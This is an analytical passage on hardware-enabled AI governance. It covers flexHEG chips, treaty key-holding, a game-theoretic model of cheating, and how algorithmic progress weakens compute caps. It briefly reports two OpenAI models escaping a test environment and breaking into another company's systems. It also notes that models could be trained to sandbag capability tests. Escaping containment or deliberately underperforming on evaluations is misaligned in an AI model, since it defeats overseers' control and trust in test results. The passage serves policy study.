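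Omohundro used the same example, and accepts that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. He replies that the models should go deeper. For memory, they would include the chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour. For the most important infrastructure, the specified class would include every attacker that obeys the laws of physics. He argues that this goal is reasonable because physicists already have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws at everyday energies, and engineers have models that ultimately rest on it. He adds that the models must also cover ways an attacker could undermine their assumptions, such as by secretly weakening the steel in a beam.

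One critic answered that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't provide a usable model of a real object. Engineers use different approximations for glass fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and choose many of them by experiment. Nobody could use quantum field theory alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. Others thought this too pessimistic, since physicists often know what an approximation leaves out and why they can safely ignore it.

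The critic seems to have the stronger argument about enclosures. An attacker may amplify an effect that is safe to ignore in normal use. Researchers can extend a model to cover interference between memory cells only because somebody has already discovered it. The flexHEG engineers don't count on such proofs either, and regard physical defences as much harder to verify formally than software or chip logic. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI tools that help engineers check a chip's design for security flaws before manufacture, which is a different task from proving that a sealed box will withstand a laboratory's attacks. A proof could still help by ruling out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the others.

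The 2024 bet on whether anyone would make a provably unpickable lock by the end of 2026 was meant to test this idea on something much simpler. The two sides required at least three matching locks, partly so that a damaged one wouldn't end the contest. The sceptic would win if someone picked the lock, perhaps in an open challenge at a hacking conference. If nobody made a credible attempt to pick it, each side would give half its stake to charity. The team that runs the forum where they made the bet would settle disputes.

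They left open what counts as picking the lock. One reader asked about a key-shaped electronic device with pressure sensors and self-adjusting cuts. Another thought that finding a definition without loopholes was much of the challenge, so the two sides shouldn't have to settle on one before betting. Omohundro suggested physically separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing a lockpicker can reach carries information about the right key. He declined to bet, saying he thought such projects should happen, not that they would.

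The co-author who took the other side lowered their odds but did not concede. In early December 2026, the bet had less than four weeks to run, and the discussion contained no record of a finished lock or a settlement. If the sceptic wins by default, that would be poor evidence that such a lock is impossible, since nobody seems to have seriously tried to make one. But a lock is a far easier case than an AI chip, because it has no secret key passing through its circuits and no heat to get rid of, and its owner wants it to work.

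## Would rival governments accept such hardware and keep to the agreement?

A governed AI chip would partly protect its owner's rivals. A government will accept one only if it can tolerate whoever holds the private keys that sign the chip's updates and licences. The holder could be the chip's owner, the government with power over the manufacturer, or a group of states acting together.

### Keys in one country's hands

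If the owner holds the keys, nobody else can stop its chips, and the owner can end the arrangement by no longer sending proofs or by letting a temporary commitment lapse. A government that accepts this arrangement gives up little, and its rivals gain little from it. If the owner is a company, its government can also order it to stop cooperating.

The chip manufacturer's government is in a much stronger position than its rivals. Nvidia signs the firmware for its own chips, and the United States could pass a law requiring that firmware to demand an American licence. Only the United States could then stop the chips in the other country, change the terms or end them. This would suit export controls but not a mutual slowdown, because China would be relying on the United States to restrain itself.

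Chinese officials were already suspicious of such controls in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry tracking features, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

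Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that they had no kill switches either and should never have them, because hackers and hostile states would exploit any built-in way to disable a chip. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them.

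Reber's distinction usefully allows a chip that helps its owner prove things to others, or one that the owner voluntarily binds to a cap, while ruling out compulsory operating licences. Petrie and colleagues themselves describe such a licence as effectively a remote off-switch when a chip needs one for general use. A public design would answer the complaint about secrecy, but it would not remove the off-switch or the risk that someone steals the keys.

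The dispute also points to a problem with how the hardware is likely to develop. In the path that Petrie and colleagues sketch, American export controls and companies' demand for security motivate funding for the early versions. Governments then require them for some exports, and states later adapt them for an international agreement, perhaps after a serious AI incident. By then, China might have seen the same components as an American weapon for years. Foreign experts would have to review the existing design and help produce an approved replacement. Until they finished, an agreement reached in a crisis would have to rely on the distrusted version.

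### Keys shared among several states

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe the arrangement they consider simplest. The factory loads each device with the public keys of a few major states or blocs, called approvers, and the device accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it. Any approver can therefore veto a change, but none can impose one alone or exempt its own chips. The rules can never be stricter than the least strict approver will accept, and each additional approver slows the negotiations. Smaller countries might act together as a single approver.

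Voting would be faster but more dangerous for outvoted states. If three votes out of five are enough, three states can tighten the rules against the other two. They could throttle a type of chip that only one country uses heavily, or pressure the leading country into sharing its technology. If an update needs *k* votes out of *n*, a state can block it alone only if it holds at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which is three in this example. The major powers would probably insist on a veto.

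Because rulesets expire, one approver could halt all the world's governed chips by refusing to sign a replacement. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips might do this on purpose. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the old ruleset.

It is hard to say how few signatures should be enough to extend a ruleset. If one is enough and all the approvers agree to lower the compute cap, one of them could still secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset and keep using it at a hidden site, where the devices could not detect that a newer one existed. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, two approvers can refuse to sign until the third meets their demands. A possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number every signature and would not sign conflicting versions,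 but nobody has worked out the details.

Licences involve a similar choice. A chip that accepts a licence from any one of five governments stops only if all five refuse, whereas any one government can stop a chip that needs licences from all five.

### When would cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether two rival powers would keep an agreement. Each can cooperate, or defect by secretly breaking the rules to get ahead. When the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both.

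Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth *U*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If *r* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that whoever defected first wins a race that does not, then defecting is worth

*U* × (1 − *r*) × *w*

The agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. The side that defects second can expect *U* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *w*).

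The published summary of the result is that an agreement would hold if defecting gives at most a 75 percent chance of winning, a race carries at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. Multiplying these figures gives

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125

This is just above 1, so at exactly 75 percent a state would gain very slightly by cheating. The true break-even point is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent, as the appendix gives. The main text also has the condition that winning be worth *at least* 1.5 times as much, but the agreement is stable only if winning is worth *at most* that, as in the appendix.

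Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a long way.

| Value of winning (agreement = 1) | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The result depends most on the value of winning, which is the number with the least evidence. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping its present position would put the value near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10. Two equal powers that expected the winner to take everything would each put it at 2, and cheating would then be worthwhile at slightly better than even odds. At 3, a state would gain by restarting the race even if its rival was more likely to win.

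The 10 percent figure is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised this to 10 percent because the researchers were allowing for the possibility of cooperation, and because a race could also cause a great-power war. But heads of government will act on their own estimates, which may be much lower.

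Even a state that is certain to win should not defect if the chance of catastrophe, *r*, is greater than 1 − 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of winning. That threshold is one third if *U* is 1.5. (The appendix gives the threshold as 1/*U*, or two thirds, but that does not follow from its own inequality.) Aarne and Petrie admit that this case is unrealistic, because a state that far ahead could give up some of its lead to reduce the danger.

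Losing to a rival is probably better than a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the break-even point in the basic case drops from 74 to about 68 percent, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement in which the chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable than one with an automatic ruleset, unless a state could do decisive damage within hours, which they thought implausible in 2025. With verification alone, either side can break the rules at any time, but the other can respond the same day, so the first to defect gets little advantage. In the model, defecting at even odds is worth only 0.68. An automatic ruleset is harder to break, but a state that breaks it may be far ahead before its rival can free its own chips. It could even use its veto to stop the other approvers from loosening the rules in response. But when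 a verification agreement fails, both sides have vast numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden and dangerous race.

The same calculation applies to joining the agreement. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning could expect 1.08 from racing, so it would turn down an equal agreement worth 1. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17 percent, or if the other side offered concessions worth another 0.08.

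### Leaving by making new chips

A state with its own chip industry could leave an agreement by making AI chips without guarantee processors, and even an automatic ruleset could not stop it. For the same reason, states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need the hardware. Inspectors in the factories could report a state for making chips without the processors, but they could not make it stop.

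Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would take about 950,000 chip-months if each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A state that made 100,000 ungoverned chips a month and put each batch to work as it arrived would finish the run in about four and a half months. At 20,000 chips a month, it would need nearly ten months. A rival that noticed within the first month would have at least three months to respond.

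A government could leave the agreement faster by using unregistered older chips. A hidden stock of 300,000 chips of the same speed could finish the run in just over three months, with no factory for others to detect. Aarne and Petrie would therefore begin with a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, then recall some of them to have the new hardware fitted. They doubt that a census could ever prove that no secret government data centre exists.

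A verification agreement leaves a rival the least time to react to a violation, because the chips are already installed and unrestricted. A million of them could finish the same run in 29 days. If each side reported monthly, a state could start the day after one report and finish before the next was due. With weekly reports, its rival would learn of the run, or at least notice a missing report, with about three quarters of the run left.

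Detection helps only if the other side can respond. Under a verification agreement, the other side can start its own training run at once. But if the rules require every approver's signature, its governed chips stay locked unless the state that has just left agrees to release them. A rule could unlock all parties' chips automatically when one party leaves, but someone would have to notify the devices of the departure, and could end the agreement by sending a false report.

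Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. No country had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips when they wrote, but China is trying to build one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. A complete domestic supply chain would make it easier for China to leave an agreement, and China is unlikely to give up the effort in order to join one.

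### Sovereignty and the abuse of power

Even a government that expected the agreement to last might refuse to let foreigners decide what its computers may do. Aarne and Petrie take this objection seriously. They also worry that a worldwide system for controlling computation would be easy to abuse. A coalition could use it against a political opponent, or a government against its own citizens.

One proposed safeguard is to limit what the system covers. The hardware would go only into specialised AI chips, not phones or personal computers, and participating states would promise, perhaps in their constitutions, to use it only against real threats to international security. Requiring several states' signatures would make it hard for any one of them to turn the rules to its own purposes. Irrevocable basic rules would also protect small users, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions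 could include such rules.

Another safeguard is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Designers could make updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Governments might choose a ratchet after a disaster, starting with a ban on all large computations and then adding exceptions. This would protect owners from new demands, but nobody could make them install a fix for a security flaw, or a tighter limit if better algorithms made smaller computations dangerous.

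Proponents of chips that only verify reply that these chips give governments no new power to coerce anyone. They argue that the user knows what each proof reveals and can refuse to provide it, and that a government determined to spy on its citizens already has easier ways. But a company that refuses may lose its supply of chips, and its own government can make refusal a crime. The hardware would also make it easier to check compliance with intrusive demands, so governments might make more of them.

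Aarne and Petrie's last argument is that governments will adopt such a system only if they come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose controls anyway. Hardware could make those controls more private and give more countries a say in them. This is a fair reason to prefer a flexHEG to inspectors reading a company's code. It is a weaker defence of compulsory rulesets, which could let governments stop every AI chip in a country at once, as ordinary regulation cannot. On sovereignty, the strongest case is for Petrie and colleagues' most modest version, in which the chips verify, owners may bind themselves temporarily, and nobody can force an update.

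### The demand for a slowdown in 2026

People at the leading AI companies have begun to ask for something of this kind. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

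The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Experts told her that the companies wanted governments involved because none of them could credibly slow down alone. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

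Amodei went further on 12 September and called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*. ABC News noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the agreement would be harder to put into practice. These statements create a demand for verification but commit no one to a cap or to special chips.

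The United States and China have agreed on much less. In May 2026 they decided to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in September they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

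Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). None of the agreements announced so far caps training compute or allows either country to inspect the other's chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

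Statements from Washington do not suggest that its leaders hold views that would make an agreement stable under the stability model. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which implies that he places a high value on winning. Trump responded to the September warnings by complaining that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

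### What would bring China to a deal?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that restrains both countries.

Aarne and Petrie give reasons to expect the same refusal from any country behind in AI. Equal caps on training would not keep two countries equal, because the one with more chips could run more AI researchers and improve its algorithms faster. The country behind would also want a limit on total computing power, access to the leader's models, or a veto over large training runs. The leader would rather keep its advantage and promise not to threaten anyone, for example by not developing technology that could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. But if an unforeseen weapon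 appeared later, the weaker country would have lost most of its leverage to object.

In the stability model, a threat of throttling could also lead a rival to accept a worse agreement. Suppose the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning an open race and China has 30 percent. Winning is worth 1.5, and the race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.95 to the United States and 0.41 to China, so both would prefer an equal agreement worth 1 to each. If the agreement instead fixed China in second place and was worth only 0.35 to it, China would race. But if throttling halved China's chance of winning, racing would be worth only 0.20 to China, and it would prefer even this agreement.

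But the same throttling would raise the American chance of winning to 85 percent and the value of racing to 1.15. The United States would then no longer want an equal agreement, and would be tempted to hold out for the permanent lead that Salib expects China to refuse. The threat leads to an equal deal only if American leaders also fear the race, which in this example means putting the chance of catastrophe above about 22 percent.

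The United States is already restricting China's access to chips without such a deal. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expect further restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If they are right, the threat will weaken each year, and China will be better able to make AI chips that no foreign government can control.

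## What would a compute limit fail to slow?

Even if every important government signed the agreement, every new AI chip contained a guarantee processor, and nobody defeated these processors, AI could still become more capable. Training runs would stay below the agreed number of operations, but developers would find ways to get more out of each operation, with help from models they had already trained, and some chips would remain outside the system.

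### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Algorithmic progress is any improvement that lets a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, such as cleaner data or a better network design. If training efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* operations in *t* years' time will achieve what would now take

*C* × *g*^*t*

With efficiency tripling each year, a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would permit, after two years, capabilities that would now take 9 × 10^26 FLOP. To keep the permitted capabilities constant, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year, to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

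Tripling each year is close to the usual estimate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures equivalent to between 2.8 and 4 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also gives a factor of three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months, based on a comparison of training compute estimates with an index of model capability. That result relies partly on subjective weights.

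MIRI's figure concerns capabilities that somebody has already reached. Later developers can copy the leader's methods or train on its model's answers, so catching up takes less compute than going first. A cap intended to stop more groups from building today's best models would therefore lose effectiveness faster than one intended to stop anyone from building something new.

Small experiments give a lower rate. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports training models with public methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

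An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, could account for less than 100-fold at small scales, or about 1.5 times a year. The two figures may differ partly because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a compute cap would also slow algorithmic progress a little, because developers could no longer move each new method to a bigger run.

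*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might have found only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks this correction is small and applies to the rumoured tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

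| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Basis | When a 10^26 cap permits what now takes 10^27 | Cap after two years that would hold capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 3.6 years | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Typical published estimate | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Rumours mentioned by Davidson | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, for catching up | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

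The falling cost of using AI is a separate measure from these rates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is the cost of answering the questions with a finished model, so it also reflects cheaper hardware and smaller models. It provides little evidence about how fast a training cap would have to fall, but it suggests that limits on running AI would weaken quickly too.

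### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

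This doesn't mean that training efficiency is growing seven times as fast. Loss falls both when a developer uses compute more efficiently and when it uses more compute, which a cap would stop. The data also come from a single company and a small test set taken from its own code.

A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of compute. If that is right, the recent rate may not last. METR's figure is therefore a reason to plan for efficiency gains faster than threefold a year, but it cannot replace that number.

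Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A compute cap would at least count the operations used in that stage.

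### Who would lower the cap?

A flexHEG device could accept a lower cap as a routine update, but governments would first have to agree on how low to set it. They would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, and companies usually keep that secret. If every major power had a veto, any one of them could refuse to sign a lower cap, and the existing one would restrict AI development less as efficiency improved.

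The signatories could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule at the start. The cap might fall by two thirds every year unless they all voted to keep it higher. Disagreement would then leave the cap too strict instead of too loose, which is safer but would give owners of large data centres a strong reason to oppose the treaty.

Another option is to limit a model's loss instead of its compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Under the plan described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, since they would bring a developer to it sooner. But the limit would miss reinforcement learning. Scores are also hard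 to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently or train on different data, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes.

### Research by models that already exist

A cap on training would not stop people from using finished models for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

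Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. Staff complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

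It is harder to say how much this speeds up AI development as a whole. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

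A training cap might increase automated research, since chips that can't be used for a larger training run can run more agents or test ideas in small training runs. Limits on the links between chips would also do little to slow this research. In the earlier example, a pod of 128 chips generated 100,000 tokens a second over a slow link. If each agent needs 100 tokens a second, that pod could run 1,000 agents. Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is equal to about 780 such pods, so it would allow a single system of about 780,000 agents.

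This research could speed itself up. Davidson describes the feedback with a number *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the research effort on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and progress could accelerate sharply with no new hardware. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to estimate *r*.

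### What governing inference would add

To slow automated research, governments would have to regulate running models as well as training them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In October 2026, this rule would have limited OpenAI to models finished by January. Those models were probably no better at these tasks than the ones that succeeded 23 percent of the time in March.

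A guarantee processor could check part of this rule by computing a digest of the model's parameters when the chip loads them, looking up the model's date in a signed register, and blocking any model that is too new. But the rule applies only to AI research, and the chip could not reliably determine whether an agent fixing a program was working on a training method or a payroll system. Lifland and colleagues say auditors would have to classify the interactions in which companies use AI to automate research.

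Another proposal is that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including secret work on new models. A chip could measure how much computation went to each account, but it couldn't show whether a customer was independent or a front for the company. An auditor would still have to investigate everything in the rule besides the amount of computation.

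All this depends on knowing where every copy of a model is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. FlexHEG devices could restrict where models trained on them can run, by encrypting the parameters so that only approved devices can use them. But they could not recall a model whose parameters are already on somebody's hard disk.

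### Chips outside the system

A cap would be most likely to miss chips that people bought before it existed, and better algorithms would make those chips more useful. A chip too slow to train the newest frontier model may still be fast enough to reproduce last year's. An agreement would probably also leave most gaming cards alone, because Aarne and Petrie want to keep governance hardware out of personal computers to protect ordinary users, although the cards' slow connections make large training runs difficult.

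An international ban would also change where large runs take place. Scher and Thiergart expect an honest frontier project to use a few huge data centres, whereas a government hiding one might spread it across sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, and find them by tracking chips instead of looking for large buildings.

If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a site with 5,000 chips would need 19 months to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Ten such sites could do it in about two months if they worked together without losing speed. But if efficiency triples each year, then two years from now a single site could train an equally capable model in about nine weeks. About 560 chips would then be as useful for training such a model as 5,000 are today, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips to keep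 the same level of control.

Small projects have some disadvantages. Distant sites have to exchange data over slower links, and results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small runs benefit less from new algorithms. Even so, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a worrying possibility. If efficiency grows fast enough, soon after frontier models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

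Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEGs to govern only the most compute-intensive frontier of AI. They assume that some determined groups will always be able to find a concentration of chips without guarantee processors, and that intelligence agencies will still have to look for them. This limitation is serious if the danger comes from many small groups, but matters less if it comes from the few largest projects, which are also the hardest to hide.

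### What a chip cannot observe

Even a governed chip can't detect a user's intent or most of the research that makes training more efficient. Someone can work out a better training method on paper, test it in a run far below the cap, and send the result to a colleague in a short message.

Nobody has specified safety well enough for a chip to check it directly. The device could instead run a standard test of the model's abilities during training and stop the training if the score rose above an agreed limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest this, but warn that a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. They call making tests robust to this a very difficult open problem. FlexHEGs might be able to check that no such training had taken place, but it would be hard to do this without revealing how the developer trains its models.

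A genuine low score could also be weak evidence of safety. If governments forbid models that can design a virus, the test has to cover the ways a model might help design one, including ways the test's designers have not thought of. The guarantee processor can prove that a particular model got a particular score, but people have to decide whether that score shows the model is safe. A compute cap avoids that question, but compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

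### How much time could a cap buy?

The best reply to these objections is that a slowdown only has to delay dangerous systems until researchers can verify them, and even an imperfect cap causes some delay. The length of that delay depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves.

Imagine a dangerous system that would arrive in two years without a cap. At the recent rate of fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would by then use 25 times as much compute as now. If governments freeze compute at today's level, better algorithms have to make up that factor of 25 as well as the gains they would have produced anyway. The extra time this takes is

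ln 25 / ln *g*

where *g* is again the yearly gain in efficiency. The delay is about 2.9 years if efficiency triples each year, 1.4 years if it grows tenfold, and nine months if it grows 60-fold. The last figure is probably too pessimistic for a new kind of system, since there would be no leader to copy.

Automated research would shorten the delay. If the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic also applied to training efficiency, a threefold yearly gain would become about eightfold, and the delay would shrink from 2.9 years to 1.5. That is a large assumption, because METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, and some of that progress came from sources other than training efficiency. A delay of one and a half to three years seems a reasonable guess for a fixed cap that works. It could be much shorter if AI research begins to accelerate itself, or longer if new methods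 depend heavily on larger training runs.

A falling cap could stay effective for longer, but only until it reached the size of runs that small clusters can do. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a cap that fell by two thirds a year would reach 10^23 after a little over six years. The pod of 128 chips could do a run of that size in nine days. At MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year, the cap would have to fall that far in 20 months.

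Governments would also need to lift the cap carefully. If factories kept making chips during a two-year freeze, developers' first large run afterward could use 25 times the compute and methods nine times as efficient, a 225-fold jump in effective compute. The acceleration at OpenAI in 2026 may have come from a smaller backlog of this kind, if gw's explanation is right. Raising the cap in steps would spread out the jump and give researchers time to examine each generation of models before the next.

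## What exists in late 2026, and what could stand in for the missing hardware?

A cap could buy that time only if rivals could check that everyone was keeping to it. In late 2026 they would have to rely on ordinary AI chips, which can encrypt their work, sign some statements about their software and help to show which country they are in. Nobody appears to have built the sealed chip that the flexHEG reports describe. Much of the recent work is on ways to monitor the data centre around the chip without changing the chip itself.

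### What is already in the chips

Confidential computing is the closest thing on the market to a guarantee processor. It encrypts data while the chip is using it and lets the chip sign a statement about the code it has loaded. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, listed a more robust version of Nvidia's confidential computing among four technologies that might let rivals verify how AI chips are used. IFP judged that none of the four was mature.

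Today's version would be a poor basis for a treaty, because researchers keep finding ways to break this kind of protection. If an American data centre sent China a signed statement that its chips ran only approved software, China would also have to trust that Nvidia had not secretly given the data centre a key for forging such statements. A flexHEG's public design and factory inspections are meant to remove that suspicion.

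The 2024 flexHEG memo expressed hope for prototypes by the end of 2025. Almost a year after that date, nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a working guarantee processor, or an enclosure that can both seal and cool a frontier chip. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the 2025 design study, but building a device would cost much more. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification of any kind. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so few of these researchers can afford hardware they might ruin. IFP thinks industry won't pay for the technology alone because it is too far from being a product.

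### Where the chips are

Location checking has advanced further, mainly because the United States wants to stop smuggling. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If somebody could gather them all into one cluster and each averaged 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine weeks.

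By December 2025, Nvidia had developed a chip location feature, an optional software update that used the confidential computing in its newest chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). Nvidia presented its wider monitoring service as a convenience for customers, who would install a program that reported on the health and use of their chips. The company repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

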